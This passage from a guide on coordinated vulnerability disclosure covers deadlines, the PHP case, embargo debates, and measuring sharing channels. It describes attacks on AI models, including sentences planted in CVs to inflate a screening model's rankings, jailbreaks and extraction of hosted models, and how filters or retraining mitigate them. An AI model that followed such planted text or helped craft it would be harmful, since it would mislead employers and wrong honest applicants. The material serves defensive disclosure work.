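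5. **Reproducing material, for the developer's repair team and an agreed laboratory.** This part holds 40 pairs of invented CVs, identical except for the added skills, along with the scores and the wording that raised them most. The developer names each person who may open it.

The firm runs the test on 1,000 past shortlists, and 40 of them change. It can tell the affected employers which applicants to reconsider, even though nobody at the firm has seen a CV written to exploit the weakness.

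## Setting deadlines and repairing what has no patch

The developer in that example promised employers an update by 15 January. To choose such a date, a supplier has to estimate how long the repair will take, how long users will take to install it, and how likely an attacker is to find the weakness in the meantime. The supplier may never be able to fully repair a weakness in a model, in which case it has to decide what else to deliver by the date.

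### The arithmetic of a deadline

If an attacker has a chance q of finding a weakness in any one month, the chance of finding it within t months is 1 − (1 − q)ᵗ. The table counts 30 days as a month.

| Chance per month | 14 days | 30 days | 45 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 5% | 7% | 14% |
| 10% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 27% |
| 30% | 15% | 30% | 41% | 66% |

Shortening a deadline from 90 days to 30 lowers the risk of rediscovery before the deadline by about 9 percentage points if the monthly chance is 5%, and by about 36 points if it is 30%. The 2017 studies of rediscovery imply a monthly chance of less than 2%, so even 5% would require attackers to have become much better at finding flaws.

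A short deadline can also do harm, because if the supplier can't finish in time, attackers learn of the weakness while users have no patch. Whether to wait for the patch depends on what users could do without it. Let H be the harm if nobody is protected, r the chance that an attacker finds the weakness during the wait, s the share of H that the patch would prevent, and m the share that users could prevent today if somebody told them about a mitigation. Publishing now leaves harm of (1 − m)H. Waiting leaves [1 − (1 − r)s]H on average, so it is better only if (1 − r)s is greater than m.

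For example, if a patch would prevent 80% of the harm and a mitigation would prevent 50%, the supplier can justify waiting about 40 days for the patch when the monthly chance is 30%, and about nine months when it is 5%. These numbers are illustrative, and the formula assumes that the supplier can't share the mitigation privately. If it can, waiting becomes more attractive.

Adoption time affects s, because a patch protects only those who install it before attackers reach them. WWT's *Fifty-five days is a long time in cybersecurity* quotes a report which found that, in 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities attackers are known to exploit, down from 38% the year before. The median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43. *The Last Hurdle* (fatherlinux, 2026) draws on 25 to 30 conversations with users of Red Hat's Linux products and concludes that installing finished fixes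 on every machine gets less attention than finding flaws or writing fixes.

If only a fifth of users would install the patch in time, a mitigation that protects half of all users is worth publishing at once. A supplier can also release the patch before publishing details of the weakness, though this helps little with open-source software, since attackers can read the patch.

### Anthropic's shorter deadlines

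On 16 November 2026, Anthropic announced new deadlines for flaws its researchers find in other organisations' software. Suppliers will get 30 days instead of 90 for flaws of high or critical severity, and 45 days for the rest. The change applies only to reports sent from 1 January 2027. If a maintainer doesn't respond, Anthropic will aim to involve an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. Once a patch is available, it will wait 30 days instead of 45 before publishing full technical details.

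There are several exceptions:

- If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the deadline remains seven days.
- If the software is hard to update, as in critical infrastructure, or the repair requires a change to a technical standard, Anthropic will agree a timetable with the supplier.
- The policy doesn't cover flaws that AI has found and no person has reviewed.
- Some serious flaws have already passed the old 90-day deadline without publication. Their maintainers get another 30 days.

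A 30-day deadline could be hard to meet, as the repair of PHP shows. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the security company Calif reported the more serious flaw on 11 August. The foundation's security staff made fixing it their top priority and eventually worked through weekends. The patch came out on 21 October, 71 days after the report. It is unclear whether Anthropic's exceptions would have covered PHP, though the repair risked breaking many extensions that other people maintain.

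But the case also supports deadlines, because PHP's developers had known of the underlying problem since 2024. The foundation calls the delay a "structural failure" and blames the security team's decision process and its lack of resources. A deadline in 2024 might have forced a decision before AI made the flaw exploitable.

Anthropic says it will include guidance with each report, and a patch or mitigation where possible. It will also agree on a pace with maintainers before sending them many findings. This should help, but in early November the company knew of patches for only about 12% of the vulnerabilities it had reported. Unless repairs speed up a great deal, many of the new deadlines will pass without a patch.

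### OpenAI's plan

OpenAI took part in the PHP response through Patch the Planet, its programme for securing open-source software, and proposed a general procedure on the day of the release. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* presents the response as a coalition of maintainers, researchers and security providers. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, sets out the five stages that OpenAI proposes for critical flaws in widely used software:

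1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, assess it, and build and test a repair. They also have AI models look for ways around the repair and for related flaws.
2. Organisations that can protect others get a head start. A distributor might adapt the repair for an older release, for instance, while a security company writes filters to block attacks.
3. The group brings in governments.
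4. Once the repair and the publication plan are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the release, the group publishes guidance and keeps helping operators to install the patch.

Maintainers decide which organisations to tell early by considering how many people each can protect, how much time it needs, and whether it can keep the information safe. Each recipient gets the detail its job requires, which may include a working exploit.

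Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI is still asking maintainers and others how long to wait before publication. Its plan lists events that should make the group reconsider the date: an attack, a leak, a public patch that reveals the flaw, or a stalled repair that increases the danger to users. A second report of the same flaw, such as Wiz's report of the PHP flaw 13 days after Calif's, is also a good reason to reconsider, because it suggests that the monthly chance of discovery is higher than the group assumed.

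A fixed deadline can expire while people are still working in good faith on a difficult repair. Without a deadline, someone has to declare that the repair has stalled, and the people responsible for it are the least likely to do so. A group can avoid both problems by setting a date at the start and agreeing which events will change it.

### Maintainers' objections to embargoes

Some maintainers would rather drop most embargoes than argue about their length. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of vulnerabilities published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Maintainers also have to read reports that turn out to be wrong. Between July and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

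In April, Stanley wrote on the oss-security mailing list that he was considering making reports public immediately. His projects allow embargoes of up to 90 days, but handling so many reports in private was causing accidents that broke embargoes before distributors had enough warning. Public reports would also let many more people help with repairs. Colleagues replied that AI searches are slow and expensive, so a flaw that one search finds isn't necessarily trivial for others to find. Stanley decided to keep telling his colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes.

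Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that researchers once gave maintainers rare insight and kept it confidential, and maintainers owed them a prompt response in return. Now attackers can get the same insight by running a model. But Valsorda adds that attackers, like maintainers, probably struggle to tell which of a model's findings are real. A confirmed report would save attackers that work, which is a reason to keep it private.

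The file-transfer project curl asks people to report flaws of low or medium severity in its public issue tracker and keeps private reporting for serious ones. Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, recommends this to other projects because secrecy makes repairs much harder. Volunteers working under embargo can't use their public code repository or its automatic tests, or ask the wider community to review a fix. He admits that his predictions about the benefits of going public are speculation.

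Companies that prepare fixes or protections for others, such as Red Hat, tend to defend embargoes. In *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit*, Space Rogue (2026) describes how colleagues at the security company Semgrep prepared protections and customer notices for a serious flaw in November, but another company published about six hours early, before the patch was out.

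These positions differ less than they seem to. A mild flaw does little harm if attackers learn of it early, yet keeping it secret takes volunteers nearly as much work as keeping a critical flaw secret. Embargoes are most useful when a few recipients can protect many people before publication. In the PHP case, Cloudflare switched on filters for the websites behind its network at 3:02 a.m. UTC, hours before the patch came out, according to *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026).

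### Why a model's weakness may have no patch

All these deadlines are set on the assumption that somebody can write a patch. *Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is often untrue of AI, and that attempts to apply ordinary security reporting to it are "doomed to fail". A software vulnerability is usually a mistake in a particular piece of code, whereas an attack on a model typically works by changing its inputs or training data. There may be hundreds of methods for computing a suitable change, so a developer that blocks one malicious input has not necessarily blocked the next.

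The same weakness may also exist in nearly every model, so no single supplier can remove it. Its cause can be hard to trace because it may lie in poor data, reused weights, or the training code. Some defences come with mathematical guarantees, but these are reliable only for smaller models. For larger models, even measuring how well a defence works is hard.

In March 2020, CERT/CC published a notice about classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method for neural networks. An attacker who can influence the input can make such a classifier give a wrong answer. CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution and noted that the harm depends on what the model is for. The notice covered a whole class of models from many suppliers, so an embargo until everyone had a patch would never have ended. In such cases, a coordinator can still publish general advice and handle urgent failures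 in particular products separately.

Suppliers can often reduce the danger of a weakness they can't remove, so "doomed to fail" is too strong. Anthropic blocked Amazon's technique with a new classifier within weeks, without changing Fable 5's underlying capabilities. For a model, the deadline should therefore apply to a tested mitigation, and the supplier should say what risk remains.

Bieringer and colleagues suggest that organisations collect harmful inputs into "disclosure datasets" and share them in batches. Developers could then prepare for the next round of improvements without running a full disclosure process for every example. The screening firm, for instance, could send the developer a collection of new CV tricks every three months. But a universal jailbreak is too dangerous to leave until the next batch. Batching also makes theft more harmful, because a thief who stole a batch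 would get many working inputs at once.

They also want suppliers to show the exact model version to anyone who may need to report a problem, including ordinary users. Without the version, a finder can't tell whether a repair has failed or has not arrived yet. Public identifiers won't solve this problem for jailbreaks, at least at OpenAI, whose policy on assigning vulnerability identifiers excludes jailbreaks.

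### What the repairs cost

The times in this table are rough, and a developer may use several of these repairs for one weakness.

| Repair | Time needed | Main cost | Effect on copies the developer doesn't run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on inputs or outputs | Days | Blocks harmless requests and misses some attacks | None unless the customer installs it |
| Restricted feature | Days | Legitimate users lose the feature | None unless the customer restricts it too |
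| Withdrawn version | Hours | Customers lose the service or return to an older model | None unless the customer stops using it |
| Retraining | Weeks or months | Computing, testing and unexpected changes elsewhere | None unless the customer replaces the copy |

An *input filter* checks what goes into the model, and an *output filter* checks the answer before anyone uses it. Suppose the screening firm receives 10,000 applications, of which 100 contain planted text. A filter that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the honest applications will flag 90 dishonest applications and 198 honest ones. The firm should therefore send flagged applications to a recruiter instead of rejecting them. An output filter could also send the recruiter any application whose score falls sharply when the firm removes the suspicious passage.

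Retraining changes the model itself, so it may work against variations that a filter misses. However, a developer that trains only on the reported examples may fix little else. Tan and colleagues found that further training on human preferences lowered the success of their jailbreaks only slightly. Retraining can also change the scores of applications unrelated to the weakness, so the firm has to retest the whole tool.

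Restricting a feature is sometimes the quickest solution. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, found that an outsider could recover part of some hosted models by sending many requests and analysing the numerical details in the replies. They told the services they knew to be vulnerable, and some others where a variation of the method might work. OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the method harder to use before the researchers published in March 2024. These changes mitigated the weakness but did not patch it, because a service has to return some information to be useful. Such changes can also inconvenience customers who had a good reason to use the extra detail.

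A developer can withdraw a hosted version within hours, but everyone who depends on it loses it, as Fable 5's users did for more than two weeks. A firm that plans to fall back on an older version should test it before an emergency, because it may have faults too. The screening firm can also fall back on recruiters, if employers have enough of them.

### Fine-tuned copies and downloaded weights

To benefit from a retrained base model, the screening firm has to repeat its fine-tuning using its original hiring records and settings. If it has since deleted some applicants' records, as privacy law may require, it can't reproduce its old model exactly and will have to test the new one more thoroughly. A filter on the developer's servers can cover the fine-tuned copies hosted there, but not the firm's copy, which runs on a cloud company's machines.

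If the weights are public, the developer can remove the old version from its website and mark it as vulnerable, but copies will remain elsewhere, some under new names or in other formats. Outsiders can also compare how the old and new versions respond to the same inputs, which may help them find the weakness.

The developer therefore needs separate dates for publishing the warning and the input that triggers the weakness. It can publish the warning as soon as users can do something to protect themselves. It can't know in advance when the input will be safe to publish, so it should review that decision regularly, perhaps every six months. By the time of a review, the old version may have few users left, or the method may already be widely known.

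### A timeline for the screening tool

Suppose a researcher finds that a certain kind of sentence moves almost any application to the top of the ranking. There is no sign that applicants know about it. The developer expects to produce a filter within a week and a retrained model within five weeks. The firm then needs about two weeks to repeat its fine-tuning and test the result. The developer and the firm add two spare days and agree with the researcher to publish on day 52.

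| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The researcher sends the developer a report with an invented CV that reproduces the failure |
| 1 | The developer acknowledges the report and names a contact |
| 3 | The developer confirms that versions 3.1 and 3.2 are affected, warns the cloud company and drafts a public notice |
| 4 | The cloud company forwards the warning; the firm tells employers to stop automatic rejections and check top-ranked applications |
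| 7 | The developer supplies a filter |
| 12 | The firm finishes testing the filter on past applications and switches it on |
| 35 | The developer supplies a retrained model, version 3.3 |
| 50 | The firm finishes fine-tuning and testing, and replaces its old copy |
| 52 | The developer and the researcher publish the affected versions, a general description and the protective steps |
| 82 | They publish more technical detail, but withhold the sentence if it still works on copies in use |

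If an attacker has a 10% chance of finding the weakness in any month, the chance over 52 days is about 17%. But the firm has its filter from day 12, and the chance of discovery before then is only about 4%. If the filter works on real applications, having it early therefore protects the firm more than getting the retrained model slightly sooner would.

To retest, the firm first tries the original CV and new variations that the developer hasn't used in training. If none of 300 variations causes a failure, the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such variations would cause one. It then reruns ordinary shortlists to see what else has changed. Finally, it searches past applications for the sentence, including those that arrived before the filter, and tells employers which rankings to reconsider.

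If the new model fails the retest, the firm keeps the filter and the recruiters' checks. The publication date can stay, but the notice should say that the repair is incomplete. The developer should keep its repair team available after publication, because publicity may lead others to examine the same component. Two days after the PHP patches, somebody disclosed another serious flaw in the language. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, reports that PHP was still preparing the fix on 19 November.

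#### If the weakness leaks early

Suppose the sentence appears on a jobseekers' forum on day 20. Within a couple of hours, the developer should tell everyone under embargo that it is public. That same day, the developer should publish the notice it drafted on day 3 and offer the filter to every affected customer. The notice shouldn't repeat the sentence. The firm already has the filter, so it can concentrate on applications that arrived after the forum post. Retraining continues as planned.

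If the leak comes on day 5, before there is a filter, the firm should stop using the scores until it has one.

The parties should agree beforehand who can end the embargo and on what evidence. PHP's maintainers and Chainguard, one of their distributors, quarrelled over this. On 20 October, two days before the planned release, identifiers for the PHP flaws began to circulate online. According to *PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026), PHP brought its release forward by a day, and half an hour later Calif mistakenly posted a video of a working exploit. The next morning, more than six hours before the new release time, Chainguard released software containing the patch, which it had received under embargo.

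Lorenc said he acted because attacks had begun. The PHP Foundation accused Chainguard of unilaterally breaking the embargo and said it had found no working exploit in public. Both accounts could be accurate, because attackers can use an exploit without publishing it. The early release protected Chainguard's customers, but it also gave attackers a patch to study while other distributors were still preparing theirs. Under the sample clauses, either party could have published protective advice immediately. The clauses should also require consent from a named person, reachable at any hour, before anyone releases a patch early.

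The notice should also be easy to act on. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that operators spent the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the patch and how to tell whether it had installed. The developer can answer such questions in the notice it drafts on day 3.

#### If the developer does not answer

If the researcher has heard nothing by day 3, they should try another contact at the developer and ask the cloud company for help. They shouldn't send the CV that reproduces the failure to a general support address. By day 15 they should ask CERT/CC to step in. CERT/CC can bring in the cloud company and the firm, which can start protecting applicants even if the developer never replies.

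The firm can write its own filter, test version 3.0 and return to it, or look for another model. If CERT/CC first contacts the developer on day 15, its usual 45-day deadline will fall on day 60. CERT/CC can then publish the affected versions and the protective steps. The researcher should still withhold the sentence, because other companies may be using the model without a filter.

The developer may not reply until day 58, and then ask for two more weeks. If an attacker has a 10% chance of finding the weakness each month, the delay adds about a 5% risk that one finds it while some customers know nothing about it. The researcher and CERT/CC could agree if the developer names a release date and warns all its customers immediately. If the developer only says it is investigating, they should publish on day 60.

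## Checking whether a sharing channel works

A channel can meet every deadline in its terms and still protect nobody if its warnings go to the wrong companies or the recipients ignore them. Reports are easy to count, but their number is a poor measure of whether the channel works.

Suppose one channel sends the screening firm 400 warnings a year, of which 390 concern versions the firm doesn't run. Another sends three, and each time the firm changes a setting before any applicant exploits the weakness. The second channel is far more useful. Counting reports also doesn't show what happened to them. Garrity noted in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic had cited thousands of serious vulnerabilities when its public ledger listed only 27 findings as fixed.

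When a channel carries few reports, members may be trusting it with a few serious matters, or they may have stopped using it. To find out which, the host can list the weaknesses in members' components that became public during the year and check how many had been shared there beforehand. If five out of six had been, the channel is probably working. Outsiders can't make this check for the Frontier Model Forum, which reports that its members share information but publishes no figures.

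### Six events and their order

Householder and Spring (2022), in *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?*, observed that few indicators existed for how well coordinated disclosure works. They proposed judging each case by the order in which six events happen:

- **V**: the supplier (vendor) learns of the vulnerability
- **F**: a fix is ready
- **D**: users have deployed the fix
- **P**: the public learns of the vulnerability
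- **X**: an exploit becomes public
- **A**: attacks occur

CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* explains why most of the 720 orders of six events are impossible. A supplier must know of a vulnerability (V) before it can fix it (F), and the fix must exist before users can deploy it (D). That leaves 120 orders. The model also assumes that suppliers follow public news, so V comes either before the public learns of the vulnerability (P) or immediately after. Publishing an exploit (X) also makes the vulnerability public, so P comes either before X or immediately after it. Only 70 orders, called histories, satisfy all these rules.

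CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories* lists twelve preferences about which event should come first. Nine are that the supplier's awareness, the fix and its deployment should each come before public awareness, a public exploit and attacks. Two more are that the public should learn of the vulnerability before an exploit appears and before attacks, because users often have to install the fix themselves. The last is for an exploit to become public before attacks, though this isn't advice to publish exploits. CERT/CC reasons that attackers have a bigger advantage when they strike before any exploit is public.

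The best history, V-F-D-P-X-A, satisfies all twelve preferences, and the worst, A-X-P-V-F-D, satisfies none.

To rank the histories in between, Householder and Spring asked how often chance would satisfy each preference. They assumed that at every step, each event that could come next is equally likely. Any of four events (V, P, X or A) can come first. The best history then has a probability of 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2, or 1 in 384. The worst has a probability of 1/4 × 1/3, or 1 in 12, because the rules fix the order of the remaining events once A and X have happened. Without skill, the worst history is therefore 32 times as likely as the best.

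CERT/CC's *Reasoning over Possible Histories* adds up these probabilities to get the chance of satisfying each preference.

| This event comes first | Before public awareness | Before a public exploit | Before attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier aware | 33% | 67% | 75% |
| Fix ready | 11% | 33% | 37.5% |
| Fix deployed | 4% | 17% | 19% |
| Public aware | | 50% | 67% |
| Exploit public | | | 50% |

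A history gets −log f points for each preference it satisfies, where f is how often chance satisfies that preference. Preferences that chance rarely satisfies are worth more points because satisfying them suggests more skill. Each history's total determines its rank from 1 (worst) to 62 (best), with some ties.

### Separating skill from luck

A channel with many finished cases can compare its results with chance. CERT/CC's *Discriminating Skill and Luck in Observations* defines a skill coefficient for each preference:

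α = (observed frequency − f) / (1 − f)

A coefficient of 1 means that every case satisfied the preference, 0 means that the channel did as well as chance, and a negative number means that it did worse than chance. For example, a supplier that knows of 70% of vulnerabilities before attacks begin scores −0.2, because chance alone would give 75%.

Suppose a channel has finished 20 cases, and a fix was ready before attacks in 15 of them. Its coefficient is (0.75 − 0.375) / 0.625 = 0.6. But 20 cases are too few for a precise result. CERT/CC's method for estimating uncertainty gives a range of about 54% to 91% for the true frequency, so the coefficient could be between about 0.27 and 0.85.

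CERT/CC's *Benchmarking CVD* reports positive coefficients for most preferences in two sets of real cases, and concludes that current disclosure practice shows skill. It also warns that nobody can readily test the assumption of equal chances. Attackers never use most vulnerabilities, so a fix often counts as coming before attacks when no attack was ever going to happen. CERT/CC infers from other research that users may deploy the fix before attacks in about 95% of cases. A channel that matched this average would score 0.94, whether the cause was skill or attackers' lack of interest. Comparing a channel with similar channels would therefore be more informative than comparing it with chance, once enough of them record the dates.

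### Two invented cases

In the first case, a researcher reports a flaw in the library that the screening firm uses to read PDF files. The maintainers immediately tell the public which feature to switch off, and then release a patch. Users install it before attacks begin, and somebody later publishes an exploit.

In the second case, a researcher reports a flaw in the library that runs the model. Attackers break into several companies before the patch is ready. The maintainers send users the patch privately and publish an advisory once the users have installed it. An exploit appears later.

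| | PDF library | Model-serving library |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | V-P-F-D-A-X | V-A-F-D-P-X |
| Preferences satisfied | 9 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Points (natural logarithm) | 8.4 | 10.9 |
| Rank out of 62 | 49 | 52 |

The second case ranks higher, even though attackers got in before anyone had a patch. Its maintainers earn 5.5 points for having the fix ready and deployed before the public knew, which rarely happens by chance. In the first case, having the fix ready and deployed before the attacks earns only 2.7 points. The ranking gives more points to rarer outcomes, but rarity doesn't always match how well an outcome protects people. CERT/CC acknowledges that outcomes could be ranked in other ways, such as by how much money each one saves. A channel meant to prevent harm should give the most weight to whether users were protected before attacks.

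The model also leaves out timing, so a patch that users install an hour before an attack counts the same as one they install a year before.

### Where the model fits AI badly

"Fix ready" is hard to define for a weakness in a model. For the sentence that moves almost any application to the top of the ranking, the developer supplies a filter on day 7 and the firm switches it on by day 12. The sentence appears on a jobseekers' forum on day 20, applicants start using it on day 21, and the retrained model arrives on day 35. The history is V-F-D-X-P-A, which ranks 61st, if the filter counts as the fix, but V-X-P-A-F-D, which ranks 11th, if only the retrained model does. A supplier could therefore greatly improve its record just by counting the filter. The channel should record separate dates for the mitigation and the repair, and say which one it uses for "fix ready".

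It may also be unclear when the supplier became "aware". *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's defined intent and scope. A supplier that never wrote down what the model was for may know for months that the model favours long lists of skills without agreeing that this is a flaw. The date the supplier received the first report is harder to dispute.

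"Fix deployed" is a single event in the model, but users install a fix over weeks or months, and some people who downloaded an AI model's weights never will. The channel could count the fix as deployed when, say, 90% of known affected users have it. When the same jailbreak works on several developers' systems, each developer needs its own history, because one may have a filter before another has read the report.

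### The audits of Automated Indicator Sharing

The US government has for years measured one sharing channel, the Automated Indicator Sharing programme (AIS), which CISA launched in 2016. Members send CISA machine-readable *indicators*, such as the internet addresses that attackers use, and CISA passes them to other members. AIS deals mainly with signs of attacks, not weaknesses in components, but it has had many of the problems that an AI channel could have.

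The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG) audits the programme every two years. The figures below come from the latest audit, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
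| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Sharing through CISA's threat-sharing service fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because a federal agency stopped contributing over unspecified security concerns, according to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*, which covered the 2024 audit. The auditors also blamed CISA's lack of a strategy to recruit and keep contributors. CISA had paused its outreach in May 2022 without explanation, and at least one major organisation learned of the programme only through its own research. The auditors recommended a recruitment strategy with performance measures, which CISA had not finished by September 2025.

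The apparent recovery in the 2024 total came largely from a single company, which joined that March and supplied 89% of the public collection and 83% of the federal one. Without it, the total would have been about 1.5 million. The total also adds the collections together, so it probably counts an indicator twice if it appears in both.

Even when the numbers were rising, few members contributed and many found the indicators hard to use. DHS OIG's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020) found that only 2 of 188 participants shared indicators in 2017, and 9 of 252 in 2018. Of 17 participants who gave feedback, 11 said the indicators lacked the context they needed to choose a response. CISA had no dedicated staff for the programme, and its manager spent a fifth of her time on it in 2018. DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information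 Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) reports that CISA couldn't validate its count for 2020, the record year.

The *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), by the intelligence agencies' inspector general (IC OIG) and six others, says that auditors checked 34 indicators and found that CISA had shared them on time. But a Treasury security team told the auditors that information from CISA arrived weeks or months after the attackers had been active. The team received CISA's indicators through another company's service, which may have caused some of the delay. Even so, a channel's host needs to measure when recipients get a warning, as well as when it sends the warning.

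Recipients may not answer, though. The 2025 auditors asked 135 participants for their views and heard from 10, all private organisations. The participants they interviewed found the programme useful, but members who had lost interest were probably less likely to reply.

### What to measure

| Measure | What it would show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach every affected party | Whether the last company heard before attacks began | An average hides one company that waited for weeks |
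| Share of recipients who acted | Whether they could use the warning | Some may report steps they didn't take |
| Exposure confirmed by retest | Whether the steps worked | The retest may cover only the original input |
| Leaks | Whether members keep information confidential | Many leaks go unnoticed |
| Duplicate reports | How easily others find the same weakness | Popular components attract more searches |
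| Refusals | Who declines to answer, repair or pass on a warning | Some refusals are justified |

A good result on one measure can hide a bad overall result. If a warning reaches 90% of the affected companies, 70% of those act on it, and 80% of those that act pass a retest, the channel has protected only about half of the affected companies.

These measures can also replace the guesses in the rule for deciding whether to share. The retests help estimate how much harm recipients prevent, the duplicates help estimate how likely an attacker is to find the weakness, and the leaks help estimate how risky each extra recipient is. Estimating a low leak rate takes many cases. If a channel sends 30 warnings to ten members each and none leaks, its operators can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1% per recipient, assuming they would have noticed a leak.

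The host should investigate before it calls a duplicate report a leak. OpenSSL's developers took the second report of Heartbleed as a sign of a possible leak, but Codenomicon had found the flaw independently. CERT/CC advises considering how many people are interested in the product before judging whether two reports are independent. An apparent leak may also come from a supplier that published its fix before the others were ready, as jericho.blog (2026) describes.

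### Test reports and marked copies

A *test report* is a harmless warning that the host sends through the channel to see how far and how fast it travels. For instance, the host could have the model's developer send out a notice asking each company to reply with the version it runs. If the cloud company receives it within an hour and the screening firm nine days later, the delay is at the cloud company. The notice should be labeled as a test so that nobody switches off a working product. Members should agree to such tests when they join, and the host should use them sparingly with overstretched volunteer maintainers.

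A real weakness that affects many suppliers can also test whether a sharing channel works. Light Blue Touchpaper, a security blog, describes how one industry-wide disclosure let researchers see which suppliers patched quickly, reluctantly or not at all.

To trace a leak, the host can give each recipient a slightly different copy of a document. Two harmless phrasings in each of five places are enough for 32 distinct copies. The technical instructions must stay identical in every copy. For the screening tool, each recipient's example CV could name a different invented employer. If that employer later appears in a real application, the host knows which copy leaked.

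A mark can show which member's copy leaked, but an intruder may have stolen that copy from an honest member. Rewriting the document can remove the marks, and an attacker who uses the information without publishing it may leave no trace. Marks can therefore help to confirm a leak but can't rule one out. They might still have helped members of Microsoft's early-warning programme, who never learned the findings of its inquiry into the suspected SharePoint leak.

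### Common failures

#### Members who only receive

In AIS, the signs of trouble were that very few members contributed and one company supplied most of the data. CISA tried webinars, and a 2022 upgrade let members contribute anonymously, but in 2024 the programme had only about a third as many participants as in 2020. Microsoft's programme offers a stronger incentive by giving more notice to members that share data on attacks. A channel for AI components shouldn't penalise every member that sends nothing, because a small firm may rarely discover a weakness, but the channel can still ask such firms to confirm that they acted on each warning.

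#### Reports buried in volume

Recipients who stop opening warnings, or can't say which ones they acted on, may be getting too many. The Department of Energy told the 2025 joint review that its industry partners had "information-sharing fatigue". CISA added a score that members can use to filter indicators, and the Treasury team accepted indicators only from sources with a good record.

Reports can overwhelm suppliers too. Moussouris advises them to build up the staff and procedures to handle reports before inviting more. Her company says it helped Zoom reduce its backlog by 37% within weeks when reports surged in 2020.

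#### Suppliers who understate severity

Open Source Security (2026) argues that companies have a financial reason to call a vulnerability an ordinary bug, or to lower its rating from critical to low. Embarrassment may also motivate them. *People were not happy when admitting mistakes* (Rivera Pérez, Tjin Tjoen Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 security professionals from 15 organisations about defensiveness in disclosure programmes.

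One sign that a channel isn't working is that a supplier nearly always grades weaknesses as less severe than other people do. To check, the host can remove the names from ten old reports and ask an outside expert to regrade them. If honest disagreements went either way equally often, the supplier's grade would be lower in nine or more of the ten only about 1% of the time. For ordinary software, a competing CVSS score exposes the disagreement but doesn't make the supplier act.

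#### Small downstream firms left out

A supplier may report that it warned everyone on its list, while companies that were never on the list learn of the weakness from the news. To check for this, the host can ask a random sample of the component's users when they first heard of the weakness. As Ruohonen and Timmers explain, the EU's NIS2 directive tasks national response teams with identifying and contacting everyone concerned. But a team can't contact a firm if it doesn't know which components the firm uses.

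As another remedy, the vLLM project let any organisation that uses the library apply for advance notice. A firm that doesn't know about this option won't apply, so a supplier should include directions for applying in the component's installation instructions, where every new user is likely to see them.
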